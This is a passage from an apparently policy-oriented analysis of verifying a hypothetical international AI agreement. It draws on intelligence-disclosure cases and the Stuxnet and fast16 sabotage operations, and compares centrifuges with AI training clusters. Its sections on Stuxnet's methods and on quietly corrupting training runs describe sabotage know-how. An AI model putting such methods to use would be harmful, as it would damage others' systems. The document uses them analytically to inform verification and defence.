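| Shares evidence with allies | A few trusted governments | Control over who else learns of the source |
| Briefs an international body | The body's experts and, through them, its members | The source, if a staff member or a member state leaks |
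| Makes a public claim without evidence | People who already trust it | Credibility, and clues in the wording of the claim |
| Releases selected evidence | Neutral governments and the public | The source of that evidence, and others like it |
| Points to open sources | Anyone willing to check | Little, unless the choice of where to look gives away a tip |

The rows are ordered roughly from least to most public. The last choice is an exception because it can reach the widest audience and still protect the original source.

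### Private protests

On March 26, 1986, Libyan and East German officials met in East Germany. The next day the US State Department bluntly told the East German envoy in Washington that Libyan terrorists were planning an attack in West Berlin and that East Germany should restrain them. Files that came to light after the Cold War show that East German officials concluded the Americans had an agent among the planners. American officials later said there had been no agent and that all the evidence came from technical collection.

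The East Germans therefore looked for the wrong kind of source, which protected the real one but could have led to an innocent person's death. The warning didn't stop the attack either. On April 5 a bomb exploded in La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers.

A private protest can also leave two governments disagreeing about what was said. The Center for American Progress's *Going Critical* describes how James Kelly, a senior American diplomat, told North Korean officials in Pyongyang in October 2002 that the United States had discovered their secret uranium enrichment program. American officials said the North Koreans had admitted to the program, but North Korea later denied this. Other governments had only the two sides' accounts of a closed meeting. The 1994 agreement that had frozen North Korea's plutonium program soon collapsed.

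Governments may still have good reasons to keep a violation quiet. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, argue that publicity can weaken a rule, because it shows other states how common cheating is and makes the violator look more threatening. If a state learned that its rival had secretly trained one forbidden model, it might start its own covert project. A private protest makes sense if the violator is likely to stop, but the government needs some way to check that it has stopped.

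### The 9M729 and the price of patience

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. In 2013 American officials privately told Russia that they believed it had tested one, and in July 2014 they said so publicly, without naming the missile. They gave Russia much more detail than the public, including the coordinates of tests and the names of companies involved. Russia replied that the Americans had shown no proof. The United States named the missile, the 9M729, only in late 2017.

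In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how the violation worked. The treaty let a state test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land, even at long range. Russia first fired the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then fired it less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either set of tests could have looked legal by itself, and the violation was clear only to someone who knew that both launchers had fired the same missile.

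That explanation is useful for AI verification because a developer could similarly split a forbidden run into jobs that each look permissible. It also revealed a good deal about American monitoring, since Coats had to say that analysts could match the missiles.

A few days later, all the NATO allies jointly declared that Russia had violated the treaty. The Dutch government had already said that its own intelligence confirmed the American finding, which made it harder to dismiss the case as a Washington invention. But more than four years had passed since the first public accusation, and Russia had finished testing the missile and begun to deploy it.

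### Taking the evidence to inspectors

Acton (2014) explains in *International Verification and Intelligence* that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to go and look. The IAEA needs the agencies' help, since by Roberts' count it detected violations itself in only one of four prominent cases of illicit nuclear activity, North Korea.

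In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The agency's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency's board saw American satellite images in a closed session that appeared to show North Korea disguising a nuclear waste site. The waste could have revealed how much plutonium the country had made. The board demanded access to two sites. North Korea accused the agency of acting on a hostile country's intelligence and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

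The images persuaded the board partly because they fitted what inspectors had already found in their own samples. Without those findings, the agency would have had to rely on the word of North Korea's main enemy. But the board still couldn't make North Korea open the sites.

The Fordow case went better. By 2009 American, British and French intelligence had spent years watching a secret enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom, and had prepared to make their findings public in case the secret came out. On September 21 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, apparently because it had learned that the three governments knew. Four days later President Barack Obama announced the discovery with the British and French leaders. Inspectors visited in October and found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges.

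After that visit, nobody needed to see the original intelligence to believe that the plant existed. According to Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, the disclosure still harmed diplomacy because it took Russia by surprise. Inspectors could confirm a hidden AI data center the same way, but confirming a training run would be harder because the operator could stop the job and delete its records before they arrived.

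Governments also protect their sources when they brief the agency. Hibbs explains that a state will often degrade a photograph before handing it over, which makes it harder to authenticate. Russia has criticized the agency's approach as "intelligence-driven", and Iran has said it is really a way for Western countries to spy on weaker ones.

### Asking people to believe it

In late 2021 American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Officials briefed allies in November, and in December they gave the press an unclassified document that predicted a force of up to 175,000 troops. In February 2022 the State Department said Russia was planning to film a fake attack as a pretext for war. When a reporter asked for evidence, the spokesman offered the statement itself as the evidence.

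Anyone could see the Russian troops in commercial satellite images, so that part of the warning was easy to believe. The images couldn't show what President Vladimir Putin intended. French and German officials accepted that the troops were there but doubted he would order a full invasion, and memories of Iraq made American assurances less persuasive. Putin invaded on February 24. The warnings didn't prevent the war, but they helped allies prepare for it and restored some trust in American intelligence. The fake video never appeared. The warning may have stopped it, or the claim may have been wrong.

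A government could use predictions in a similar way for AI. If it announced in March that an undeclared site would start drawing heavy power in April, and outsiders then saw the cooling equipment running, its next claim would be easier to believe. But the rival could make the prediction wrong by delaying the start until May.

An accused state can dismiss a claim made without supporting details if nothing later confirms it. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, Carnegie and Carson describe how the Defense Intelligence Agency accused Russia in 2019 of secret nuclear tests without giving details. Moscow called the claim a "crude provocation". That same week, the American military released a video that appeared to show Iranians removing an unexploded mine from a tanker, and even some allies questioned what it showed.

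### Three decisions to release intercepts

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace with 269 people on board. Moscow at first denied it. Japanese listeners had recorded the Soviet pilots, and on September 6 Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the United Nations, played the recordings to the Security Council. That day the Soviet government admitted that its fighter had stopped the flight. The Washington Post (1984) wrote that Moscow might never have admitted this without the recordings.

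The release taught the Soviets nothing new, according to an internal NSA account in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, because they had long known roughly what American listeners could pick up. The Soviet air force also couldn't stop talking to its pilots. The release did far more damage to the NSA's relations with its Japanese partner. A government that releases an ally's evidence may lose that ally's help.

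The recordings proved who had shot down the airliner, but not what the Soviets thought it was. President Ronald Reagan's administration accused the Soviets of knowingly attacking civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* reports that American intelligence quickly found other intercepts showing that the Soviets had mistaken it for a spy plane. NSA historian Thomas Johnson still judged the release of the recordings a "tremendous foreign policy coup" (Johnson (1999), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*).

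Revealing Libyan messages in 1986 did much more damage. On April 14, nine days after the bombing in West Berlin, Reagan announced air strikes on Libya and described messages that the United States had intercepted. He said that on March 25 Tripoli had sent orders for an attack to its mission in East Berlin, according to the text of the speech reprinted in The History Reader's *President Ronald Reagan and Libya*. Time's *Hitting the Source* reports that intelligence about further planned attacks appeared crucial in winning British support.

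The disclosure made it harder for the United States to collect intelligence and to use what it had. On April 18 Tripoli told some of its posts abroad to stop sending enciphered messages. The NSA held back its terrorism reports until it could devise tighter security. For a while it delivered them only on paper to a short list of officials, some of whom complained that the reports arrived too late.

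Reagan had described the messages without releasing them, so allies couldn't examine them. West Germany challenged the claim that they were conclusive. Hersh reports in *Target Qaddafi* that some NSA experts also had doubts, because the messages had not gone through the usual translation channels. In 2001 a Berlin court convicted four people and found that Libya's secret service had been involved in the bombing, but prosecutors couldn't prove that Muammar Gaddafi had personally ordered it.

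On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell played recordings to the Security Council when he accused Iraq of hiding weapons. In one, an Iraqi officer passed on instructions before an inspection. Powell quoted him as ordering others to "clean out all of the areas". In the State Department's translation, the officer only told them to inspect the areas. The recording was genuine, but Powell made it sound more incriminating than it was.

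Even with an accurate translation, listeners would have needed to know why the order was given. Officials hiding weapons would tell their staff to make sure nothing was left, but so would officials who had destroyed the weapons and feared an inspector would find an old shell. An engineer's message that a log "must be clean before the visit" would be just as ambiguous. A government that releases such a message should release enough of the conversation for others to test its interpretation, although this reveals more about the source.

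### Finding the same fact another way

A government can avoid showing secret evidence if it uses the evidence to find something it can show. In the 1980s the NSA helped the US Coast Guard find ships carrying drugs. One expert estimated in 1987 that intercepted messages led to more than half of the stops at sea off Florida. Prosecutors could then show the court the drugs instead of the messages.

Commercial satellite images have made it easier to show that a secret building exists without exposing an intelligence source. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States had reportedly briefed the IAEA on Iran's secret nuclear work nearly three months before an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in August 2002. That December, an American research institute published commercial satellite images of the sites. Anyone could then discuss them without mentioning classified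 information, though inspectors still needed Iran to let them in.

Analysts could look for open evidence of a secret AI data center in satellite images, power contracts, job advertisements and customs records. Smuggling cases can provide more. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes messages between smugglers, and a defendant can challenge such evidence in court. Open sources are much less useful for showing that a known data center has run a forbidden job, because little of the evidence leaves the building.

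The choice of where to look can also reveal that there was a tip. If a government published images of one warehouse among thousands, the owner would wonder why the government had picked that one. Publishing a survey of every large building in the province would hide the reason better, but it would take longer.

### Claims about DeepSeek's chips

In June 2025 a State Department official said that DeepSeek had helped China's military and obtained banned H100 chips through Southeast Asian intermediaries. TMCnet's *U.S. Official Alleges China’s DeepSeek Aided PLA, Evaded Export Controls* reports the official's claim that DeepSeek appeared in more than 150 of the military's procurement records, and the company's denial that it used banned hardware. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

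Outsiders can look for the procurement records, but the claim about the chips came with nothing they could check. Even if they found all 150, the records would show that military buyers were interested in DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, but not necessarily that the company had helped them.

That December The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, which are newer and more powerful. Smugglers allegedly installed the chips in data centers abroad, waited until they had passed inspection, then took them apart and shipped them to China, according to Bloomberg's summary, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The Information did not name its sources. Nvidia called the scheme "far-fetched" and said it had seen nothing to substantiate it (Alleyne, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*,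 2025).

In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia chips that were probably in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and Arab News reports that DeepSeek and the US Commerce Department did not respond. The Chinese embassy objected to Washington "overstretching the concept of national security", according to the Deccan Herald.

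The official added that DeepSeek would probably remove technical signs that it had used American chips. This may well be true, but it means that finding no signs of Blackwells in the released model would be almost no evidence against the accusation. There would be none whether DeepSeek had trained the model entirely on other chips or had trained it on Blackwells and removed the signs.

The February claim and the December report support each other only weakly, because readers can't tell what the official relied on. The official could have relied on the same people who spoke to The Information, but the government might equally have had excellent intercepts or imagery.

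The official named no source but may still have given DeepSeek a clue to the source's identity. DeepSeek now knew that Washington had connected the chips to one site and expected the company to hide them. If only a few employees had known all of this, the company could investigate them. The United States put its source at some risk and probably convinced few people who did not already trust Washington. If Washington knew which countries the chips had passed through, briefing their governments privately might have achieved more, because those governments could search their own customs records.

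### Why digital evidence is easy to deny

A scheduler log is only text, and anyone who knows the format can write one. If an American official published a log from a Chinese laboratory, the laboratory could say that the CIA had forged it. It could also say that American hackers had altered the real log, since someone with enough access to copy a file may be able to change it. AI tools make both stories more plausible by making forgery easier.

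The Korean airliner recordings were easier to confirm because both Japanese and American stations had recorded the pilots. A decade later Russia gave international investigators tapes from its command centers, and these matched the earlier recordings. An intruder's copy of a log may have nothing to be checked against except the original, which the accused laboratory controls.

Digital signatures can sometimes help show that stolen messages are genuine. Many email servers attach a signature to each outgoing message that only the holder of a secret key could have made, and outsiders can check it with a public key. In 2016 people used these signatures to confirm that many stolen emails of John Podesta, who ran Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, were genuine. Internal chats and logs often have no signatures, and where they do, the laboratory can claim that the intruder also stole the key.

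If a government publishes a cryptographic hash of a file, a short fingerprint of its contents, the hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since then, not that the file was genuine to begin with.

Model weights are much harder to fake. If a government presented a model more capable than any public one, somebody must have trained it. But this wouldn't show who had trained it or how much computation it took, and the government would be admitting that it had stolen the model.

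The best way to support a log may be to compare it with a physical record. If the log shows that a 40,000-chip job stopped five times in a month, the site's electricity use should have dropped sharply at those times. A forger who had not seen the electricity data would be very unlikely to guess all five times. However, inspectors would need data from the grid operator, which the state could order the operator to withhold, and batteries at the site could hide the drops.

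### Why revealed access closes quickly

A laboratory that learns of an intrusion can change passwords, fix the flaw and move its most sensitive work to another network, perhaps within days. Carnegie and Carson note that revealing a cyber capability can quickly make it unusable. If the intruding government used the same flaw elsewhere, other targets can fix it too. By comparison, a state shown a satellite photograph of its data center already knew that satellites passed overhead, and it can't easily move the building.

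The government loses its access just when it needs to check whether the violation has stopped. Suppose it detects a forbidden 100-day training run on day 30 and publishes the log on day 40. The rival announces that it has stopped the run and closes the access. The government can't tell whether the run ended or moved to a system it can't see. So before revealing an intrusion, it needs another source that can confirm compliance afterward, or an agreement that inspectors will do so.

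A government gives up much less by releasing evidence from access that has already ended. But if it waits for the access to end, the rival may already have finished the model.

### Could an international body protect the secret?

The bank vault works only if the body keeps the evidence from the accused state. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make this very difficult, because its technical body would have to share everything with both Washington and Beijing. Each country would probably keep its best intelligence to itself, as the draft allows.

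The body could instead have a small office, with no American or Chinese staff, that receives intelligence and passes on only its own conclusions. Carnegie and Carson found that international organisations rarely leak sensitive information, partly because states usually show it to a short list of vetted people. The most careful briefings happen in person, and any papers left behind go into a safe.

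Hackers are a bigger worry. An official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. They tolerate this because the secrets stay hidden from everybody else. But under an agreement between the United States and China, the accused state would usually be one of those few. The office would therefore have to keep the most sensitive evidence off networks, which would make it harder to examine a large log or test a model.

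The office would also need experts who could recognise a false report. Many of the people who understand frontier training work for American or Chinese companies, so a neutral staff might lack the skills. An international body can reject powerful members' claims, as the IAEA showed in March 2003, when its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents alleging Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. This helped the agency's reputation, although it didn't stop the war.

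A body can also lose control of evidence it has protected well. In 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran gave the Associated Press a document with calculations of a nuclear weapon's explosive yield. Hibbs concluded that the IAEA had probably already seen the document and debated whether it was genuine. The agency could do little about a state that had decided to publish, and the leak supported the complaint that other countries were using the agency to attack Iran.

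Biased sharing would also be hard to prevent. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to report their rivals and protect their friends. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have much reason to tell the body about a violation by one of its own country's laboratories. If most governments with good intelligence were American allies, the body would receive many more leads about China than about the United States. It could then accurately report that it had found more Chinese violations and still not know which country cheated more.

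Inspections that need no stated reason would solve part of the problem. The INF Treaty gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice visits to listed sites, starting at 20, and neither had to justify its choices. A government could use such a visit to follow up a secret tip without revealing it. If an AI agreement allowed ten visits a year, and the government picked three sites from intelligence and seven at random, the rival would struggle to tell which were which. The quota would reach hidden data centers only if it covered undeclared sites, which states have been much less willing to accept.

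## Stuxnet: how access for spying was turned to sabotage

A government that finds a forbidden program can try to damage it instead of persuading other countries to act. The United States and Israel reportedly did this at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, with malicious software called Stuxnet. Neither government has officially admitted it. Most public knowledge comes from researchers who took the code apart and from unnamed participants who talked to reporters. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) reports that President George W. Bush started the operation, code-named Olympic Games, and that Barack Obama accelerated it.

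### Mapping the plant

The operation began as espionage. In an interview with GBH (2012), Sanger said the attackers first sent in code called a beacon, which mapped the plant's electronics and reported back to the NSA. Iran Times reports that this took months, and that the NSA and an Israeli unit began developing Stuxnet only afterwards.

The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the code inside. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *Revealed*, reported that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic. The engineer first supplied information about the plant and later delivered the code. In 2024 Modderkolk's newspaper instead named a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, as the person who had planted the code, according to Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024). Erasmus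 University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* describes the debate in the Netherlands over how much the Dutch services had known. A service that shares a source with an ally may not learn how the ally uses that source.

### Testing on copied equipment

The Khan network had also sold Libya the type of centrifuge Iran used, the IR-1. Sanger reports that after Libya gave up its machines, American laboratories used them to build replicas and test the code. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Bush authorised the sabotage after seeing the results of a test in early 2006.

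*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) argues that the attackers must have had a complete working group of centrifuges running on real uranium gas, because empty machines respond differently to changes in pressure and speed. A government that only wanted to count Iran's centrifuges would not have needed one.

### The first version closed valves

At Natanz, 164 centrifuges in 15 stages formed a cascade, which passed the gas from stage to stage as it became more enriched. The centrifuges, a model called the IR-1, broke often, so Iran built a protection system that shut valves around a failing machine and let the rest keep running. If pressure then rose too high, other valves released gas.

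The first known version of Stuxnet turned this system against the plant. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the malware compared the labels in the plant's control files with the layout of Natanz, down to the number of centrifuges in each stage. It then waited, for about a month in some cases, until the plant was running steadily. Then it recorded normal readings and closed valves so that pressure built up inside the centrifuges. Langner found that it replayed 21 seconds of those readings to the operators in a loop. The Langner Group and Symantec disagree about what some of the valves did.

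The attackers seem to have wanted centrifuges to wear out early rather than break all at once. The code attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), this could have damaged many machines without making the operators suspicious. Langner adds that Iranian engineers could easily have found the cause of a sudden mass failure. Outsiders don't know how much damage this version did.

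### The second version changed rotor speeds

In 2009 the attackers introduced a simpler version that acted on the motors. The IR-1 normally spins at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. The code ordered 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it ordered the rotors to slow almost to a stop and speed up again over 50 minutes. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, doubt that the rotors had time to reach these extremes, but even a smaller change could have broken some of them.

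Langner found that this version did not replay recorded readings, although many accounts say it did. Instead, it suspended the normal control program, so a screen that took its figures from the controller would have kept showing the last speed before the attack. The effect on operators was much the same as that of a replay, although anyone in the hall without ear protection might have heard the machines slow down.

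This version could also spread by itself and infected roughly 100,000 computers worldwide. A Belarusian security company found it in 2010. Langner points out that the attackers had no way to switch off the code in controllers it had already reached.

### What the inspectors could see

IAEA inspectors counted the cascades at Natanz every few months. The table takes their counts from Albright and colleagues and from HotAir's *An unprecedented look at Stuxnet, the world's first digital weapon* (2014), which quotes Kim Zetter's book. Module A26, the section with the most trouble, had 18 cascades.

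| Report | A26 cascades enriching | Most other A26 cascades | Centrifuges enriching in the whole plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | Idle, under vacuum | 4,920 |
| August 2009 | 10 | Idle, under vacuum | 4,592 |
| November 2009 | 6 | Idle, under vacuum | 3,936 |
| February 2010 | 6 | Disconnected | 3,772 |

The fall of 984 between June and November counts centrifuges that Iran had stopped feeding with gas, whatever the reason. It is often confused with the number of broken machines. The agency's cameras at the plant's doors provided better evidence of breakage. Warrick's *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* reports that, according to diplomats who had seen the agency's files, workers removed 900 to 1,000 centrifuges over about six months from late 2009.

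That was unusual, though IR-1s often failed anyway. Officials told Albright and colleagues that up to 10% might fail in a normal year. With 8,692 installed, that would be at most about 435 in six months, and Iran removed a little over twice that many. Inspectors examined the machines and couldn't tell why they had failed. Iran said the machines had stood idle and needed refurbishing. A bad batch of parts could also explain the losses, though Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation.

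The dates don't match perfectly either. Sanger's sources said a late attack, a few weeks after the worm became public in 2010, disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but the cameras had recorded the removals months earlier. The sources may have meant a different event or misremembered.

Meanwhile, Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and then held steady, as workers hurried to replace the lost machines. One diplomat told Warrick that the Iranians were determined not to let the agency's reports show a drop. But Iran used more uranium for each kilogram it produced, which suggests that the centrifuges were working less efficiently. In November 2010 it briefly stopped enrichment at Natanz without explaining why (Albright, Stricker and Walrond 2010, *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*).

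### How much delay resulted

Langner estimated that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program by two years, and Sanger reported internal American estimates of 18 months to two years. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of any effect inconclusive and thought Stuxnet might have helped Iran. The Cato Institute quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who saw at best a temporary slowdown. It also notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013.

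Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. By November 2010 the number of centrifuges enriching had risen by about 1,000, to roughly 4,800. Iran had therefore taken about 17 months, close to the American estimate, to return to the level of June 2009. But its stock of uranium kept growing throughout. In February 2011 the institute's update, quoted by Iran Times, similarly concluded that the attack had delayed the centrifuge program and slowed its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of uranium.

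Even the 17 months may not all be due to Stuxnet, since Iran had other technical problems. In the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 as spares. The losses may have mattered more if Iran was short of the special metals it needed to make new centrifuges. The case that Stuxnet slowed Iran's expansion is fairly good, but there is little public evidence that it delayed an Iranian bomb by two years.

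### What Iran did next

Iran probably limited the damage by blocking the worm's connections to its controllers abroad in August 2010 and shutting down many cascades for months. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) summarises Barzashka's argument that the attack revealed weaknesses Iran might otherwise have missed and encouraged it to tighten security. Iran went on to install more centrifuges and enrich uranium to higher levels.

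Retaliation for Stuxnet is harder to trace. In 2012 an attack widely blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on American banks between 2011 and 2013. Iran had other grievances by then, including sanctions and an attack on its oil industry, so Stuxnet was probably only one of its motives.

The sabotage continued. The Intercept (2021) reports that an explosion in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, and that another explosion and a blackout followed in April 2021. Two days after the blackout, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade. That June, an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj damaged the IAEA's cameras. Iran suggested that the saboteurs might have used the cameras, which the agency denied. Iran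 did not let inspectors replace them until December, so the sabotage left the inspectors without months of evidence.

### Knowledge that served both purposes

Most of what an analyst needed to assess Natanz was also useful for damaging it.

| Fact about the plant | Use in an assessment | Use in sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Number and layout of centrifuges | Estimating how much uranium Iran could enrich | Recognising the right plant and choosing cascades |
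| Normal speed and pressure | Estimating each machine's efficiency | Knowing what would strain it |
| Breakage and spares | Predicting how fast the plant could grow | Judging how much damage would look normal |
| Models of controllers and motor power supplies | Little | Essential |

The last row is the main exception. Albright and colleagues learned that the IAEA didn't know exactly which controllers or power supplies Iran used, but it could still count the cascades and measure their output. The attackers had to know exactly which controllers and power supplies were in use. They also needed replicas to test on, code that could send commands as well as read data, a way to hide the effects, and a president's approval.

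Iran couldn't have recognised most of these additions from inside its network. A government that wanted to know how fast Iran was enriching uranium might also have planted a beacon to map the controllers. Even the first sabotage version only observed while it waited, and it could download new code. An intruder who had broken in to spy could therefore start an attack without breaking in again. Israel similarly listened through Hezbollah's walkie-talkies for years before detonating them.

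Finding the whole program would have settled the question only for someone who could understand it. No antivirus company understood the valve version when somebody submitted it to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007, and Symantec did not publish its analysis until 2013.

Related spying programs made it even harder to tell spying from sabotage. Flame, which researchers discovered in 2012, could record keystrokes, screens and nearby conversations. McDonald and colleagues found that the first version of Stuxnet contained code from Flame's developers. Duqu, found in 2011, collected information and closely resembled the second version. Flame was a spying tool, but an engineer who found it would also have had good reason to fear that its makers had built a weapon. The second version of Stuxnet could itself spy as well as sabotage. It reported the names and settings of infected computers,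 which Langner thinks could have helped the attackers find secret nuclear sites.

### A program that falsified calculations

Stuxnet broke machines, but an older program is a closer comparison with AI training because it corrupted calculations. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes the program, which dates from 2005 and introduced small, systematic errors into engineering simulations. Symantec's *Fast16* reports that it acted only on simulations that appeared to model nuclear explosions, and lowered some of the results. Experts told Zero Day that the target was almost certainly Iran, and there are signs that the United States or an ally made the program.

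The engineers may have thought their design was failing. Repeating the calculation on another computer on the local network wouldn't have helped, because fast16 spread across that network and would have produced the same error there. A check on a separate system would have exposed the error.

The code could handle up to ten versions of the simulation software. Its makers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had gone back to the older one hoping to fix the problem. If so, the saboteurs had to keep spying for the sabotage to keep working. Nobody has shown how much the sabotage delayed the engineers' work.

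### Centrifuges and training clusters

| | Centrifuges at Natanz | Chips training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Visible damage | Broken machines, which workers carried past cameras | Often none, because the job stops and restarts |
| Spare capacity | More machines in stock than in use | Some spare chips, but large losses could be hard to replace under export controls |
| Work lost in a breakdown | Little, since the uranium already enriched was safe | Usually the work since the last saved copy |
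| Hidden harm | Shorter rotor life, less efficient enrichment | A worse model, or weeks of training to repeat |

Chips also fail often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. That is about 17 a year for every 100 chips, not far from the IR-1's breakage rate, although many of the interruptions had other causes, such as network faults. One failed chip can stop the whole training job, whereas Iran could isolate a broken centrifuge and keep the others running.

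Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. If each failure takes an hour of lost work and restarting, a saboteur who caused one extra failure a day would lengthen a 100-day run by only about four days. Crashing a run is a poor way to stop it, because the saboteur would have to do it constantly and someone would investigate.

Slight corruption could waste much more training time. If it began on day 20 and engineers found it on day 70, they would have to repeat 50 days of training from the day-20 checkpoint, provided they had kept it and knew when the corruption began. Meta traced six of its interruptions to chips that had given wrong answers without reporting an error, so engineers who found such an error could attribute it to a faulty chip. They might also blame a disappointing model on its data or training method, since nobody knows in advance exactly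 how good a new model should be.

They could protect themselves by repeating a random sample of the work on a separate system. Suppose a run has a million steps and a saboteur corrupts 100 of them. Rechecking 1% of the steps would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one. If the saboteur corrupted thousands, the check would almost certainly find some, and corruption rare enough to go undetected would probably do less harm. Very small errors might still be missed because they look like ordinary rounding differences between systems.

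With AI, the knowledge needed for verification overlaps with the knowledge needed for sabotage at least as much as it did at Natanz. A scheduler log that shows a forbidden run also shows which job to attack and when it will finish. Training code that reveals a banned method also reveals what a saboteur would have to change. Sabotage requires the ability to alter something as well as read these records, but one stolen administrator's password may allow both. Some strategists have proposed threatening rival AI projects with sabotage, which gives a developer more reason to assume that an intruder intends it.

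According to Zero Day, Iranian engineers came to suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong. AI developers would have far more failures to be suspicious of. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 290,000 chips would have about 137 interruptions a day, or roughly one every ten minutes.

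## How a rival reads an intrusion, and how to lower the risk

Suppose engineers at an AI laboratory find foreign code in the system that schedules their training jobs. It has copied logs for months and damaged nothing. A rival government may have planted it to check whether the laboratory was keeping an agreement, or to learn which job to ruin. After Stuxnet, the engineers would have good reason to fear sabotage, and their government might have to respond before anyone knew the code's purpose.

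### Why a defender may assume the worst

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another, even though neither wants a fight. Buchanan (2017) argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that hacking creates a dangerous version of this problem, because states have reasons, some of them defensive, to break into each other's networks early.

Destructive code like Stuxnet usually has to fit its target, unlike a missile, which a state can build at home and aim later. A state that wants even the option of using such code in a future war therefore needs to get inside the target's systems early. A review of the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, cited in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020), found that the attackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance.

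States also break into foreign networks to protect themselves. In the 2000s the NSA wanted to know more about a group of Chinese hackers who were stealing from American networks. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the agency got into five computers the hackers used and learned whom they planned to target and what tools they had. Buchanan considers this operation defensive, but Chinese officials who found the NSA inside those computers would have had little reason to see it that way.

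An intruder who breaks in to spy could also do harm. Buchanan points out that the hackers who wiped computers at Aramco and Sony needed no more access than a defensive spy would. A government that finds an intruder therefore has to guess what it intends, and the guess will probably depend on how far the government trusts the other state, how important the network is and how dangerous it thinks hacking is in general. A government that mistakes an attack for spying could lose the network at the start of a war, and one that makes the opposite mistake could start a war.

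Technical clues help only a little in telling spying from preparation for an attack. Buchanan and Cunningham note that a burst of messages between an intruder and its code might mean an attack is coming, but routine spying can produce the same burst. An intrusion's purpose can also change. There is some evidence that the operation behind the 2015 blackout began as espionage.

Governments search their networks harder during a crisis and may find code that has been there for years. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, American officials found intruders in military computers and suspected Iraq. The hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. Buchanan and Cunningham report that the Chinese military scholar Liu Yangyue has used this case to warn that a chance discovery could set off an unintended crisis.

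### Volt Typhoon

In February 2024 the United States and several allies accused Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, of breaking into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some in Guam. Digital Watch reports signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. CISA (2024) said the hackers were positioning themselves to carry out destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict. China has denied involvement.

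The agencies had not caught the group disrupting anything. OODA Loop (2024), a security news site, noted that the group's exposed activity had so far stayed within espionage. The joint advisory, which the Australian Signals Directorate published as *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, explains that American agencies inferred the group's purpose with high confidence from its behavior and choice of targets, which did not fit ordinary spying.

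The inference is reasonable, because a water utility holds few secrets worth years of effort. Suppose analysts start with a 10% chance that a Chinese intrusion is preparation for an attack, and think an attacker is ten times as likely as a spy to choose a water utility. Finding the intruder in a water utility then raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, or a 53% chance. If the intruder also shows interest in the pump controls, and an attacker is five times as likely as a spy to do that, the chance rises to 85%.

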